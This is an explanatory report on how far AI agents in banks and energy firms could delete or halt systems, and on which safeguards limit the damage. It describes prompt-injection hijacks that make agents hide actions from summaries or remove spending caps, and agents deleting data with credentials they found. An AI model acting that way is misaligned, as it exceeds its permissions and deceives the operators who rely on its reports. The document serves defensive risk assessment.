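| Concealment | May misreport what it did, but has no instruction to hide it | May follow an instruction to leave the damage out of its report |

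How much of this an attacker can do depends on the method of attack. Someone who injects text usually has to write it in advance, without seeing the bank's systems, and it takes effect only when the agent reads it. Someone with stolen keys can explore the systems, find the backups and choose when to act.

The evidence is strongest on concealment. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. Text hidden in a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline. The competition rewarded concealment, so its results show that hijacked agents can hide what they did, but not how often they would do so without that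 incentive.

A full record of the agent's tool calls would show the action, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that such records are often too long and complex for a person to check. The entries may also look normal, because a trusted agent made the calls using its own login.

Failures that require several coincidences are also more likely when an attacker is involved. The PocketOS agent happened to find a token that could delete volumes, and the backups happened to be on the volume it deleted. A faulty agent might go years without meeting such a combination, but an attacker will look for one, so a bank cannot dismiss the risk as too unlikely.

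### Which safeguards work against both

Controls outside the model generally work whether an agent is mistaken or hijacked, because they do not depend on what the model has read. Relying on the agent's own judgement can reduce mistakes, but it fails once an attacker directs that judgement.

| Safeguard | Against a faulty agent | Against a compromised agent |
|---|---|---|
| A login without permission to delete | Works | Works, unless the attacker can get another login |
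| A backup that the agent's login cannot reach | Works | Works, with the same exception |
| Approval by a person | Works if the person understands what the command will affect | Also requires that the person sees the command itself, not the agent's description of it |
| Trial runs in staging | Catch many mistakes | Help little, because the attacker's text is probably not in the test data |
| Asking the agent to confirm its own plan | Reduces mistakes | Fails |
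| A limit that the agent can change | Prevents some accidents | Fails |

OpenAI's tests show that asking an agent to check itself is still worthwhile. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files, but no attacker. It then added a written policy on when the model must stop and get the user's approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of destructive actions from 2.9% to zero. GPT-6 Astra took no destructive actions with or without the policy, and its rate of unintended outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

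If a policy relies on the agent to ask the user before deleting records, the model decides when to ask and how to word the question. Injected text that has changed the agent's plan is still in the input when the agent reviews that plan, so the agent may approve it, skip the question, or describe the deletion to the user as routine maintenance. A separate program avoids this weakness by holding every deletion until a person approves the exact command.

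Limits are also vulnerable if the agent can change them. In *I-HITL* (2026), injected instructions led seven of the ten models tested to remove a spending cap in at least one run. The cap would have stayed in place for all ten if the agent's login had lacked permission to change it.

### A hidden instruction in a complaint

Suppose a bank with 60,000 case records uses an agent to summarise complaints for staff. A complaint about a card fee contains a hidden instruction to delete case records, and the agent follows it. The damage depends on the agent's permissions.

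If a hijacked agent has read-only access, the database rejects its delete commands. The bank loses no records, and the error alerts staff if anyone monitors for it. The agent can still do some harm, for example by leaving an urgent complaint out of the day's summary.

**Single-record edits.** An agent that can edit records one at a time but not delete them can still blank a record's contents, which has much the same effect. If the system lets it edit only the case it is working on, it can damage only the attacker's own complaint, which staff can re-enter from the original message. If it can edit any record, it can blank them all. At one a second, starting at 6 pm on Friday, it would finish all 60,000 before 11 am on Saturday. If the database capped edits at 50 an hour, the agent would blank fewer than 850 records in that time.

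If the agent has full access to the table, a single command can delete all 60,000 records, probably within seconds, so the bank is unlikely to stop it. The bank then has to restore the records from its backups and change log. If the agent's login can delete those too, the loss may be permanent.

An agent limited to single-record edits can still damage anywhere from one record to 60,000. The harm depends on which records the agent can edit and how many it can change before something outside the agent stops it.

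David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A customer cannot edit the bank's case records, so an agent reading a customer's message should not be able to either. This rule is stricter than the read-only setting because it also stops the agent from reading other customers' complaints. The agent could still summarise the message, but a member of staff or a separate program would have to compare it with other cases and update the record.

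## What an agent could delete or halt in a bank

The complaints agent in the last example could damage one record or 60,000, depending on its permissions. A bank needs to know how much damage each of its agents could do. An agent's job description is a poor guide because it covers only what the agent is supposed to do, and the PocketOS agent was supposed to be working in staging.

### Listing an agent's reach

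An agent's *reach* is everything it could change with the access it has or could find. Staff can list it in five steps:

1. List every credential the agent holds, meaning each password, token or key, and every credential in the files it can read, such as the token that the PocketOS agent found.
2. Find out which systems each credential opens and what it permits there. Staff should test this or look it up in the system itself, because the person who created the credential may be wrong about it, as Crane was.
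3. Follow the agent's output. If another program acts on a file that the agent can edit, the agent can indirectly change whatever that program can change.
4. For each system, write down the single command that would do the most damage.
5. Estimate how soon someone would notice, and name a person who could reverse the damage.

The fourth step is limited to a single command because nobody can intervene halfway through one. Two commands can do more harm, for example by deleting a backup and then the original, so the worst single command gives a minimum estimate of the possible harm. The fifth step should produce a name and a phone number that works on weekends. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that US and European regulators are already examining banks' use of agents and banks' ability to recover from serious disruption.

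Suppose a bank uses an agent to repair rejected payments, most of which have a mistyped account number. The agent has separate logins for the payment queue and a shared folder, where it saves a daily report. Every month, an employer's salary file for 9,000 people arrives in the same folder, and the overnight batch collects it at 6 pm. The agent can delete that file or change the account numbers in it. Nobody decided to give the agent access to the salary file, and a list of what it could delete or halt would omit the file if the list were based on the agent's job description.

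The table applies the last two steps to five parts of a bank. The entries are typical, but details vary from bank to bank.

| System | Worst single command | When staff would notice | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Erase the table of entries, which requires direct access to the database | Within minutes, as payments fail | Database staff, from a backup and change log |
| Overnight batch | Delete the schedule that puts the jobs in order | That night if someone is watching, otherwise the next morning | Operations staff who know the correct order |
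| Payment queues | Release every payment that the bank is holding for fraud checks | Perhaps hours later, because released payments look normal | The receiving banks, if the money is still there |
| Customer identity records | Overwrite the phone number on every record | Within hours if login codes stop arriving, but possibly weeks later if only a few records change | Records staff, if the system keeps old values |
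| Code and settings | Delete the key that decrypts a database | Within minutes | Anyone with another copy of the key, or nobody |

### Why a ledger is hard to erase

The ledger is the most valuable record on the list and the best protected. Banking software normally lets staff add entries but not change or remove old ones, which makes the ledger *append-only*. A clerk who credits £500 by mistake posts a second entry taking £500 away, and both remain visible. An agent that works through this software can't delete an entry, even if it misunderstands its task.

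This protection often exists only in the banking software. The software stores the entries in a database, where an administrator may be able to delete them directly. An agent that helps with database maintenance could therefore be more dangerous to the ledger than one that handles customers' money.

Banks also use *double entry*, which means recording every transaction as at least two entries that cancel out. If a tenant pays £200 to a landlord at the same bank, one entry takes £200 from the tenant's account and another adds £200 to the landlord's. All the entries should add up to zero, so a program can detect that one is missing, but not that both are missing or show the same wrong amount. Double entry also doesn't restore lost entries.

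Other organisations hold copies of some transactions, which an agent at the tenant's bank can't delete. If the landlord uses a different bank, that bank and the payment network between the two both have a record of the £200. But no outside institution has a record of a payment between two customers of the same bank, or of the interest and fees that the bank calculates. Customers' statements would fill some of these gaps, but collecting them would be slow because a large bank has millions of customers.

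An agent could permanently erase a ledger only if it had direct access to the database and to every backup and change log that staff could use to rebuild it. Such an accident is unlikely at a bank that keeps the database, backups and logs separate. The other four systems in the table are less protected, and damage to them can make an intact ledger useless.

### Records that lack these protections

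The ledger records how much an account holds, and a separate customer record shows who owns it. Customer records usually hold current values, so a new address overwrites the old one unless the system also keeps a history. These records have no totals that must balance, so arithmetic checks would not catch even 10,000 wrong phone numbers. Changing a single number could let an attacker receive a customer's login codes.

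Payments waiting in a queue have not reached the ledger, so the ledger's protections don't yet apply to them. The receiving bank has no record of them either. If an agent deletes the queue, customers may believe they have paid bills that remain unpaid. If it releases the queued payments, the result can be worse, because many instant-payment systems treat a payment as final once it arrives.

An agent can also halt a bank's services without deleting anything. An agent that handles fraud alerts may have permission to freeze accounts, and if it freezes all of them, customers can't pay from them. Staff can undo this fairly easily once they find the cause, but by then customers will have missed payments.

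Deleted code is often the easiest loss to repair, because developers keep earlier versions. Settings changed directly on a live machine may have no saved earlier version. Deleting an encryption key is the most dangerous case, because it makes the encrypted database unreadable, along with any backup that depends on the same key. Some cloud providers therefore impose a waiting period before they delete a key.

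### The RBS batch failure of 2012

In June 2012, a maintenance error disrupted accounts at three British and Irish banks in the same group, Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), NatWest and Ulster Bank. No AI was involved. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) investigated and described the incident in detail in its *Final Notice* (2014).

Banks generally update accounts in the evening, using a program called a *batch scheduler*. It queues jobs such as recording withdrawals, settling with other banks and changing standing orders, and runs them in the correct order. Balances are final only when the whole batch has finished.

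On Sunday 17 June, technicians upgraded the batch scheduler that NatWest and Ulster Bank shared. On Monday night the system slowed down and parts of the batch failed, but specialists completed it by entering commands by hand. On Tuesday the technicians returned to the old version. They had tested this step, but only with an unpatched version of the upgrade. The version they had installed contained a patch that made it incompatible with the old software, and many jobs then did not appear in the queues.

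Trying to undo the upgrade did far more damage than the upgrade itself. An agent asked to fix Monday's problems might well have chosen the same remedy, since rolling back to the last working version is standard practice and usually right. But a rollback also changes the production system, so it needs its own test.

Staff reloaded the missing jobs by hand. By Wednesday morning they had nearly finished NatWest's batch but not Ulster Bank's. By Thursday, Ulster Bank was more than a day behind, and jobs from different days were running at the same time and interfering with one another. Staff stabilised the RBS and NatWest batches by 25 June, but Ulster Bank's scheduler did not work fully until 10 July.

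A bank can take many nights to catch up after missing one batch if it has few spare hours each night. Suppose it has ten hours a night to run the batch. If the batch takes six hours, a missed night adds six hours of work and the bank has four spare hours a night to do it, so it catches up on the second night. If the batch takes nine hours, there is only one spare hour a night, and catching up takes nine nights.

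The FCA counted how many days each service was not fully functional:

| Service | RBS | NatWest | Ulster Bank (Northern Ireland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machines | 8 | 9 | 19 |
| Online banking | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Branch counters | Unaffected | 9 | 20 |
| Debit card payments | 8 | 9 | 19 |
| International trades and UK bonds | 29 | 29 | 29 |

Many of these services stayed available but used the wrong balances. Cash machines generally worked, but some customers couldn't withdraw money they had, while others risked overdrawing their accounts. Card payments relied on incorrect balances too, so the banks arranged a £200 stand-in limit so that customers could keep buying things. Customers later found duplicate entries on their statements and wrong interest on their accounts. Staff therefore had to deal with corrupted records as well as the outage.

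The failure affected at least 6.5 million customers in the UK, about a tenth of the population. It also affected people who banked elsewhere, because payments from RBS group customers did not arrive, and some companies couldn't pay their staff. The banks paid about £70.3 million in redress to UK customers and £460,000 to people and firms who were not their customers. The FCA fined them £42 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which also supervises UK banks, fined them another £14 million. The PRA (2014) described this as its first financial penalty.

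The scheduler would be a single entry in a list of systems an agent can reach, but the failure potentially affected 635 systems, 75 of them related to payments. RBS had its own scheduler and recovered sooner, but it still needed data from the other two banks. The Central Bank of Ireland notes that Ulster Bank's business in the Republic also relied on the group for its IT, under a 2005 agreement. An estimate of the most damage a command could do should therefore cover the systems that depend on its target as well as the target's own contents.

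The group spent over £1 billion a year maintaining its IT, so the FCA did not blame a lack of money. It criticised the group's continuity policy, which covered the loss of a whole data centre but did too little to prepare for software failures. A second data centre is little help if it runs the same faulty schedule or copies an agent's deletion. In 2010, internal auditors had identified the possibility of a batch failure. They couldn't fully test the safeguards because staff had not documented the steps of earlier rollbacks, but they left this out of their final report.

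RBS (2014) later reported that it had given each of its four banking brands a separate scheduler, which made it less likely that one fault would affect several brands. The batch also ran twice as fast afterwards, which should leave more spare time to catch up.

### When the entries are wrong

The missing RBS jobs caused obvious trouble within a day, but an agent that posts believable but wrong entries may cause no obvious trouble. Galletti (2026) argues in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent's unexpected actions can be hard to spot in real time, and that the problems can compound while it keeps working.

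Suppose an agent corrects the interest on savings accounts and posts 50,000 adjustments an hour. It gets 1% of them wrong because it misreads the rate for customers who changed products mid-month. If staff find the fault after eight hours, the agent has already posted 400,000 adjustments, including 4,000 wrong ones.

Double-entry bookkeeping does not catch a payment of the wrong amount. If an agent pays a customer £18 in interest instead of £1.80, the ledger shows £18 leaving the bank's interest account and £18 reaching the customer, so the entries still add up to zero.

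If the agent had deleted 4,000 entries instead, staff could compare the ledger with a copy from that morning and see which were missing. With wrong entries, the same comparison shows 400,000 new adjustments, 396,000 of them correct. Staff could restore the morning copy, but that would also remove the valid adjustments and everything customers had done since, including payments that had already reached other banks. Finding the wrong entries and posting corrections is usually better, though it takes longer.

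The time needed to find the errors depends on whether staff know what went wrong. Once they know that the errors involve customers who changed products, a short program can find all 4,000. If they don't, they may have to check the adjustments individually, which would take 100 people more than three working weeks at two minutes per adjustment.

Meanwhile, the errors cause further problems. One customer spends money that belongs to the bank. Another receives too little, so a direct debit fails and the bank charges a fee. That night's batch may calculate interest on both wrong balances. Correcting the original entries does not automatically reverse these effects.

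Early spot checks can limit the damage. If 1% of adjustments are wrong and staff check 300 at random in the first hour, they have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. At two minutes per check, this takes ten people an hour. If they stop the agent after two hours, there are 1,000 wrong entries to find instead of 4,000. Spot checks only work if the checker can recognise a wrong adjustment, and they work poorly for rare errors. With one error in 10,000, staff would have to check about 30,000 adjustments for the same chance.

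### The bank outages of November 2026

On Monday 16 November 2026, thousands of customers of several large US banks reported trouble using their online accounts and Zelle, a money transfer service. JPMorgan Chase attributed the trouble to a software bug affecting its internal hardware systems, according to *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* (Veiga, 2026). The bank said that this was an isolated incident, not a cyberattack, and that customers still had access to their accounts and funds, although some saw a message that certain services were unavailable.

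Accounts differ on how many banks had faults of their own. Forlini also listed outages at Bank of America and Wells Fargo. A Chase spokesperson told Veiga that other banks may have slowed down only on transactions with Chase. Zelle's operator said its network was fully operational. If Chase is right, a fault at one bank delayed payments for customers of several others.

As described earlier, Bank of America's chief executive and a spokesperson for Senator Warner's team both publicly linked the outages to hurried patches. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) also told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. That claim comes from three unnamed people who spoke to The Washington Sun, and Stanciuc's publication had not verified it.

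Microsoft had fixed more than 1,200 flaws by the middle of November, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month a year earlier, according to Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Patching this way makes an outage more likely, but that doesn't establish what caused any particular outage.

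US officials repeatedly said they had no indication of a link between the month's outages, which included failures at Microsoft, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that JPMorgan and the other companies also said there was no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that nothing indicated a link and attributed the NSA's outage to patching.

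These positions are compatible because two outages with no common attacker or technical fault can still both result from patching in a hurry. That connection is unconfirmed for JPMorgan. The bank described a bug but did not say whether a patch had introduced it, and gave Grantham-Philips and colleagues no further comment.

Banks can't solve this just by patching more slowly. Of about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, according to a researcher quoted by Reuters. That suggests many patches could wait for proper tests, but a bank can't be sure in advance which ones. Google has reported that attackers use language models to study patches and work out the flaws they fix, so once a patch is released, banks may have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw.

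An agent that installs patches could save staff time, but it would need write access to the code and settings that everything else depends on. A bad patch may also take months to cause trouble. Microsoft traced part of its November outage to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer.

### Outside agents in customers' accounts

Banks also have to deal with agents they did not install. In October 2026, major US banks reported unauthorised activity by outside agents in customers' online accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, which drew on reporting by Axios. In many cases, customers had broken the bank's terms of service by giving their username and password to a personal agent the bank had not vetted.

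An agent that uses a bank's website or app on a customer's behalf has much narrower access than one with a login to a core system. It can normally do only what the customer can, and the bank's payment limits and fraud checks still apply. It might send the whole balance to the wrong person, which could be disastrous for that customer, but it can't remove entries from the ledger, change another customer's address or stop the overnight batch.

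The risk grows if many customers use the same agent. Suppose 200,000 people connect their accounts to one product, and an attacker takes it over and sends £500 from each account. The attacker would move £100 million without needing access to the bank's core systems. Each payment might look ordinary, so the bank would have to notice the pattern across accounts.

A bank can't find these agents by listing the credentials it has issued to its own agents, because they use the customer's password and their logins may look like any other. Even if the bank detects one, it may be unable to block it without also locking out the customer, at least until the customer chooses a new password.

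## What an agent could delete or halt in an energy company

An energy company can use the same five steps as a bank to list what an agent could delete or halt, but some of the commands it lists will move or disable equipment. A disabled controller at a remote substation may need a site visit and a spare part. The harm an agent can do therefore depends heavily on how directly it can access the equipment.

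### Where agents sit in the Purdue model

Engineers describe that distance with the *Purdue model*, which sorts a company's systems into levels, from the devices that touch the physical process up to the office network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the model to show where AI is or could be used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from six other countries.

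| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valve motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1: Local controllers | Small computers that each run one process | Simple predictive models that detect faults or balance loads |
| 2: Local supervision | Control screens, and the software that collects measurements and sends commands | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble |
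| 3: Site-wide supervision | Databases of past measurements, and systems that coordinate a site | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Office systems such as billing and planning | Language models and agents that improve business processes |

Most AI models at levels 0 to 3 are predictive and turn measurements into a forecast or a warning. CISA places language models mainly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. The Californian agents that review outage requests roughly fit this pattern, because they handle requests and procedures while people make the decisions.

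Staff should classify each agent by the lowest level it can change rather than the level where it runs. For example, an agent on the office network that holds a login to the control-room software can change things at level 2.

### CISA's position on language models and control

CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). These are decisions about physical safety, such as whether a boiler can run above its normal pressure. CISA reasons that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that language models can produce plausible but false information.

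CISA is less strict about other kinds of control, advising companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does change how equipment runs, CISA recommends requiring a person to intervene at certain points, such as when a measurement crosses a safety threshold.

Every process that uses AI should also have a *failsafe*, a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control. CISA advises companies to decide beforehand how badly the AI must perform for them to switch to the failsafe, and to include AI failures in their emergency procedures. A manual failsafe requires people who can still run the equipment, and CISA warns that relying on AI can erode the skills they need to do so.

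The most useful recommendation for limiting an agent's reach is CISA's preference for designs in which the OT network sends data out and the AI has no standing connection back in. An agent that works on an exported copy of the data can't open a circuit breaker, even if an attacker has hijacked it, but it can still give bad advice to an operator who can. The guidance is voluntary, so companies may not follow it.

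### Billing, metering and maintenance records

At the business levels, an agent can cost the company a lot of money without interrupting anyone's power, for example by deleting a month of bills. Modern electricity meters usually store some past readings, so the company can often collect them again and recalculate the bills. Payment plans and complaint notes may exist only in the company's systems, so recovering them depends on its backups.

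Some business systems can affect the supply, however. Many smart meters contain a switch that lets the supplier disconnect a home remotely. If an agent wrongly marks 20,000 accounts as unpaid, and another program automatically disconnects unpaid accounts, 20,000 homes lose power, even if the agent has no access to OT.

Wrong maintenance records can cause harm much later. If an agent marks an overdue transformer inspection as complete, the transformer may fail months afterwards, possibly without anyone connecting the failure to the agent. A record that wrongly shows a power line as disconnected could endanger a repair crew, which is one reason crews test a line before they touch it.

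Damage to business systems can also halt physical operations if staff don't know how far it has spread. This happened in May 2021 at Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. According to *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), by the company's chief executive, an employee found a ransom note on a business system just before 5 am on 7 May. Criminals had encrypted the company's business systems and wanted payment for the key. Staff feared the malware would reach the OT network, so they began shutting the pipeline down at about 5:55 am, and all 5,500 miles had stopped 15 minutes later.

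The company began returning all its lines to service on the evening of 12 May, more than five days later. Nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out of fuel, according to a senator quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 117-429*. Blount told the same hearing that investigators had found no evidence of the attackers in the OT network. CISA's *DarkSide Ransomware* (2021), written with the FBI, found no indication that the attack had directly affected OT.

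The shutdown was a reasonable precaution given what staff knew at the time. A company with a hijacked agent on its office network would face the same decision. If it had a tested list of what the agent could reach, it might be able to keep the pipeline running, or at least restart it sooner.

### The operators' view of the system

Control-room operators depend on software to show them the state of thousands of pieces of equipment. If an agent stops that software or feeds it wrong data, the equipment keeps running, but operators may miss a developing fault.

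A failure of this kind contributed to the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected an estimated 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start to Ohio, where the control room of the power company FirstEnergy lost its alarms:

- **14:14.** The alarm program stalled, and no further alarms arrived.
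- **14:41.** The main server running the program failed. A backup server took over, but the stalled program moved to it intact.
- **14:54.** The backup server failed too.
- **15:08.** IT staff restarted the main server and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the control room, and the alarms were still frozen.
- **15:42.** IT staff learned that the alarms were not working. They discussed a full restart with the operators but decided against it, because the grid was already in a precarious state.
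- **Shortly after 16:00.** The blackout began.

For over an hour, nobody in the control room realised that the computers were failing. Three major power lines went out of service between 15:05 and 15:57. Neighbouring organisations phoned with warnings, but the operators discounted them because their own outdated information suggested that nothing was wrong.

FirstEnergy's alarms had failed, but its system generally went on collecting valid measurements, and operators could still control equipment. They could have checked the readings by hand if they had known they needed to. An obvious failure, such as a blank screen, might have done less harm.

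The blackout cut off 61,800 MW of demand, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. The task force estimated the US cost at $4 billion to $10 billion. The alarm failure was only one of several causes, so another loss of view would not necessarily be as costly.

An agent with limited permissions could cause a similar failure. Control rooms receive many unimportant alarms, and an agent that filters them might hide an important one. Even an agent with read-only access could leave a warning out of its summary, as the hijacked email assistant did with the contract deadline. FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself. A company that uses an agent to filter alarms needs a separate check that the filter is working, and operators need a way to see the unfiltered list.

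### Commands and controller settings

At the lower levels, an agent could cut operators off from equipment, send it a harmful command or change how it behaves. Attackers did all of these things in Poland on 29 December 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the country's national cyber response team, describes coordinated attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms and on a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers.

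At most of the wind and solar farms, the attackers logged in to the controllers that connect each site with the local grid company, using default passwords that had never been changed. They replaced the *firmware*, the basic software that runs a device, with a corrupted version, and the controllers then restarted endlessly. At other sites, they ran a command meant to delete every file on the controller.

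The grid companies could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the farms continued to generate electricity. CERT Polska judged that the attackers could have interrupted generation too, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. At the large heating plant, the attackers tried to wipe computers across the network, but security software blocked them.

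A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, came closer to a serious interruption. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that attackers switched its controllers to stop mode and set passwords that prevented staff from restarting them. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. Staff reset the controllers to their factory state and reloaded the control programs from backups, and customers did not lose heat.

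The recovery worked because the plant had those copies, but the reset permanently erased the controllers' logs. Staff began the repair at about 7:30 am, but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10 am and could have undone the work. Before leaving, they damaged another controller so badly that it could not start even after a factory reset, and a laboratory recovered no data from it.

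The plant at first blamed a mistake by maintenance contractors. Staff at a plant that uses an AI agent could make the same error by assuming the agent is faulty when an attacker has hijacked it. If they then restored the settings, the attacker could still change them again.

The damage in Poland was easy to see, but if an agent raised a turbine's temperature limit from 90°C to 120°C, there might be no visible change until the turbine overheated. By then, the wrong limit might also be in every backup, as with the bank's standing orders.

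### What physical protection and manual operation can limit

Energy systems have safeguards that banks lack, though these help with some losses much more than others. A *protection relay* detects a fault, such as too much current in a power line, and opens a circuit breaker. A pressure valve can open mechanically, without a computer. Staff can visit a site and operate some equipment by hand.

| What the agent damages | Physical protection | Manual operation |
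|---|---|---|
| Billing and maintenance records | No help | Staff can work on paper for a while, but can't recreate lost data |
| The operators' view | Protects individual pieces of equipment | Staff at each site can phone in readings, slowly |
| The ability to send commands | Equipment may continue safely at its last setting | Staff can go to the site and operate it |
| Controller settings | Helps if the protection is separate from the damaged controller | Works if the equipment has local controls |

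Physical protection prevents damage to equipment, often by disconnecting it, so customers may still lose power. During the 2003 blackout, relays disconnected lines and generators one after another as the outage spread. Protection also does little against a harmful command that looks normal. Opening a breaker is routine, so a relay would not normally prevent it, even if the breaker supplies a hospital.

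Many modern relays are computers, so an agent may be able to change them. In two cases in Poland, attackers deleted essential files from relays, which shut down and would not restart. A mechanical valve is safe from this kind of interference. When a company lists what an agent can reach, it should check whether the agent can change protective devices as well as the equipment they protect.

Manual operation is hard to scale up. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that Colonial moved nearly a million barrels of fuel manually within days of the attack, roughly what it normally carries in ten hours at about 100 million gallons (2.4 million barrels) a day. Blount told the Senate that staff had considered running the whole pipeline by hand and concluded that repairing the business systems would be quicker. He also said that many of the people who know how to operate it manually are retiring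 or have gone.

### What control-room agents can do

Published control-room agents mostly analyse the grid and leave the commands to people. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an early prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. An engineer types a question, and the agent runs established programs that calculate the cheapest safe way to operate the grid, or what would happen if a line failed.

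A user can tell GridMind to increase the demand at one point in the grid to 50 MW. The agent then changes only a model of a standard test network and recalculates the results. All the language models that Jin and colleagues tested solved a standard 118-point network every time. This is good evidence that agents can use grid-modeling programs correctly, but it doesn't show that they would choose safe actions on a live grid.

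eGridGPT, which the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory proposed in 2024, is also meant to advise. It would suggest actions and test them on a simulated copy of the grid, and the operator would decide. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) likewise describes decision support for transmission control rooms. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) connects agents to grid simulations, and lists human oversight and access based on each user's role among the industry's requirements.

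A similarly named but separate system, *Grid-Mind* (2026), assesses how a new connection would affect the grid. It passed 49 of 56 self-correction tests. Engineers can catch a failure in a planning study before anyone builds anything, but a one-in-eight failure rate would be far too high for an agent that operates equipment.

One older design comes closer to issuing commands. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that learns by trial and error and does not use a language model. It recommends actions in under three seconds. The only barrier in that workflow is an operator's confirmation, after which the system applies the action to the grid.

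None of the language-model agents described here can command a live grid on its own, but utilities may run others that they have not described publicly. The limit depends on which tools an agent has. If a utility gave GridMind a tool connected to the control-room software, the request to increase demand could affect the live grid.

### Whether agents should issue commands

One argument for giving agents more control is that they can respond faster than people. In 2003, the grid broke up into separate islands about five minutes after a critical Ohio line failed at 16:05:57. A person has little chance of understanding such an event and choosing a response in that time. Another argument is that the number of devices is growing, and nobody can adjust thousands of home batteries by hand.

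However, fast control does not require a language model. Relays and automatic generation controls have acted without human approval for decades. They follow fixed rules, so engineers can test how they will respond to a given measurement. A language model's output usually involves some randomness, and an attacker may be able to influence it through the text the model reads. The model may also be too slow for equipment that must respond within a fraction of a second.

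*Assured autonomy* (2025) argues that faster grid control needs decisions that are predictable, certifiable and guaranteed to stay within the grid's physical limits. It proposes using language models to explain the situation and let operators ask questions, and conventional mathematical methods to keep the grid within those limits. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) warns that connecting language models to critical grid functions creates new kinds of failure.

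Letting an agent issue commands is therefore hardest to justify in emergencies, where speed matters most and fixed rules work better. It is easier to justify for slow, routine adjustments to many small devices, provided that an ordinary program limits the damage each mistake can do.

### A wrong instruction to 50,000 batteries

A company manages 50,000 home batteries, each able to charge or discharge at 5 kW. Together they can draw or supply 250 MW, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. An agent decides when to use them. At 6 pm in winter, when demand is high and the batteries are idle, it confuses charging with discharging and instructs all of them to charge at full power.

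Without a limit, demand rises by 250 MW within seconds. A large grid could probably handle this because it keeps enough reserve to cover the sudden loss of a big power station. A small island grid might not, and local lines could overload if most of the batteries are in one city.

If a separate program relays the agent's instructions and limits the total change to 10 MW a minute, it can start 2,000 more batteries each minute. The full change then takes 25 minutes, which gives operators time to stop it.

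| When operators stop the change | Extra demand with the limit | Extra demand without it |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 minute | 10 MW | 250 MW |
| After 5 minutes | 50 MW | 250 MW |
| After 10 minutes | 100 MW | 250 MW |
| After 25 minutes | 250 MW | 250 MW |

If the batteries were discharging at full power when the agent made its mistake, the change would be twice as large, because they would go from supplying 250 MW to drawing 250 MW. The limit would spread this 500 MW change over 50 minutes.

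The limit must apply to the fleet as a whole, because an agent could otherwise send 50,000 separate instructions of 5 kW each, all far below 10 MW. The agent's login must not be able to change the limit, and the agent must have no other route to the batteries, such as the manufacturer's control service.

Operators also have to notice the mistake. An extra 10 MW a minute could look like an ordinary evening rise in demand, so the program should compare what the batteries are doing with the day's plan and raise an alarm when they differ. FirstEnergy's operators missed their computer failure for over an hour. If these operators were equally slow, the limit would delay the full 250 MW but not prevent it.

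The limit of 10 MW a minute also makes the agent too slow for some emergencies. If a power station fails, the grid may need all the batteries to discharge within seconds. The company can handle this without giving the agent more freedom. The frequency of the grid's current falls when demand exceeds supply, and each battery can measure the frequency and follow a fixed rule to discharge when it drops too far, without waiting for the agent.

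## Limiting what an agent is permitted to do

An agent's permissions set an upper limit on the damage it can do, whether it is faulty or compromised. A company can lower that limit in six steps. The company gives each agent its own account, removes the permissions the agent does not need, and sets the rest to expire. It then separates production from staging, removes any other credentials the agent could find, and limits how much the agent can change at once. Separate accounts come first because a company cannot restrict an agent that shares an employee's account without restricting the employee too.

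### A separate identity for each agent

Kiro and the DataTalks.Club agent both used a person's access permissions. The DataTalks.Club agent was moving a different website, and an account limited to that website could not have deleted the course database.

A separate account lets staff restrict the agent, disable it without locking anyone out, and tell its actions from the employee's in the logs. By itself, the account does little to limit the agent, because an administrator can give it the same broad permissions the employee had. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from five countries, recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys. It also advises companies to keep a register of agents and deny access to any agent not on it.

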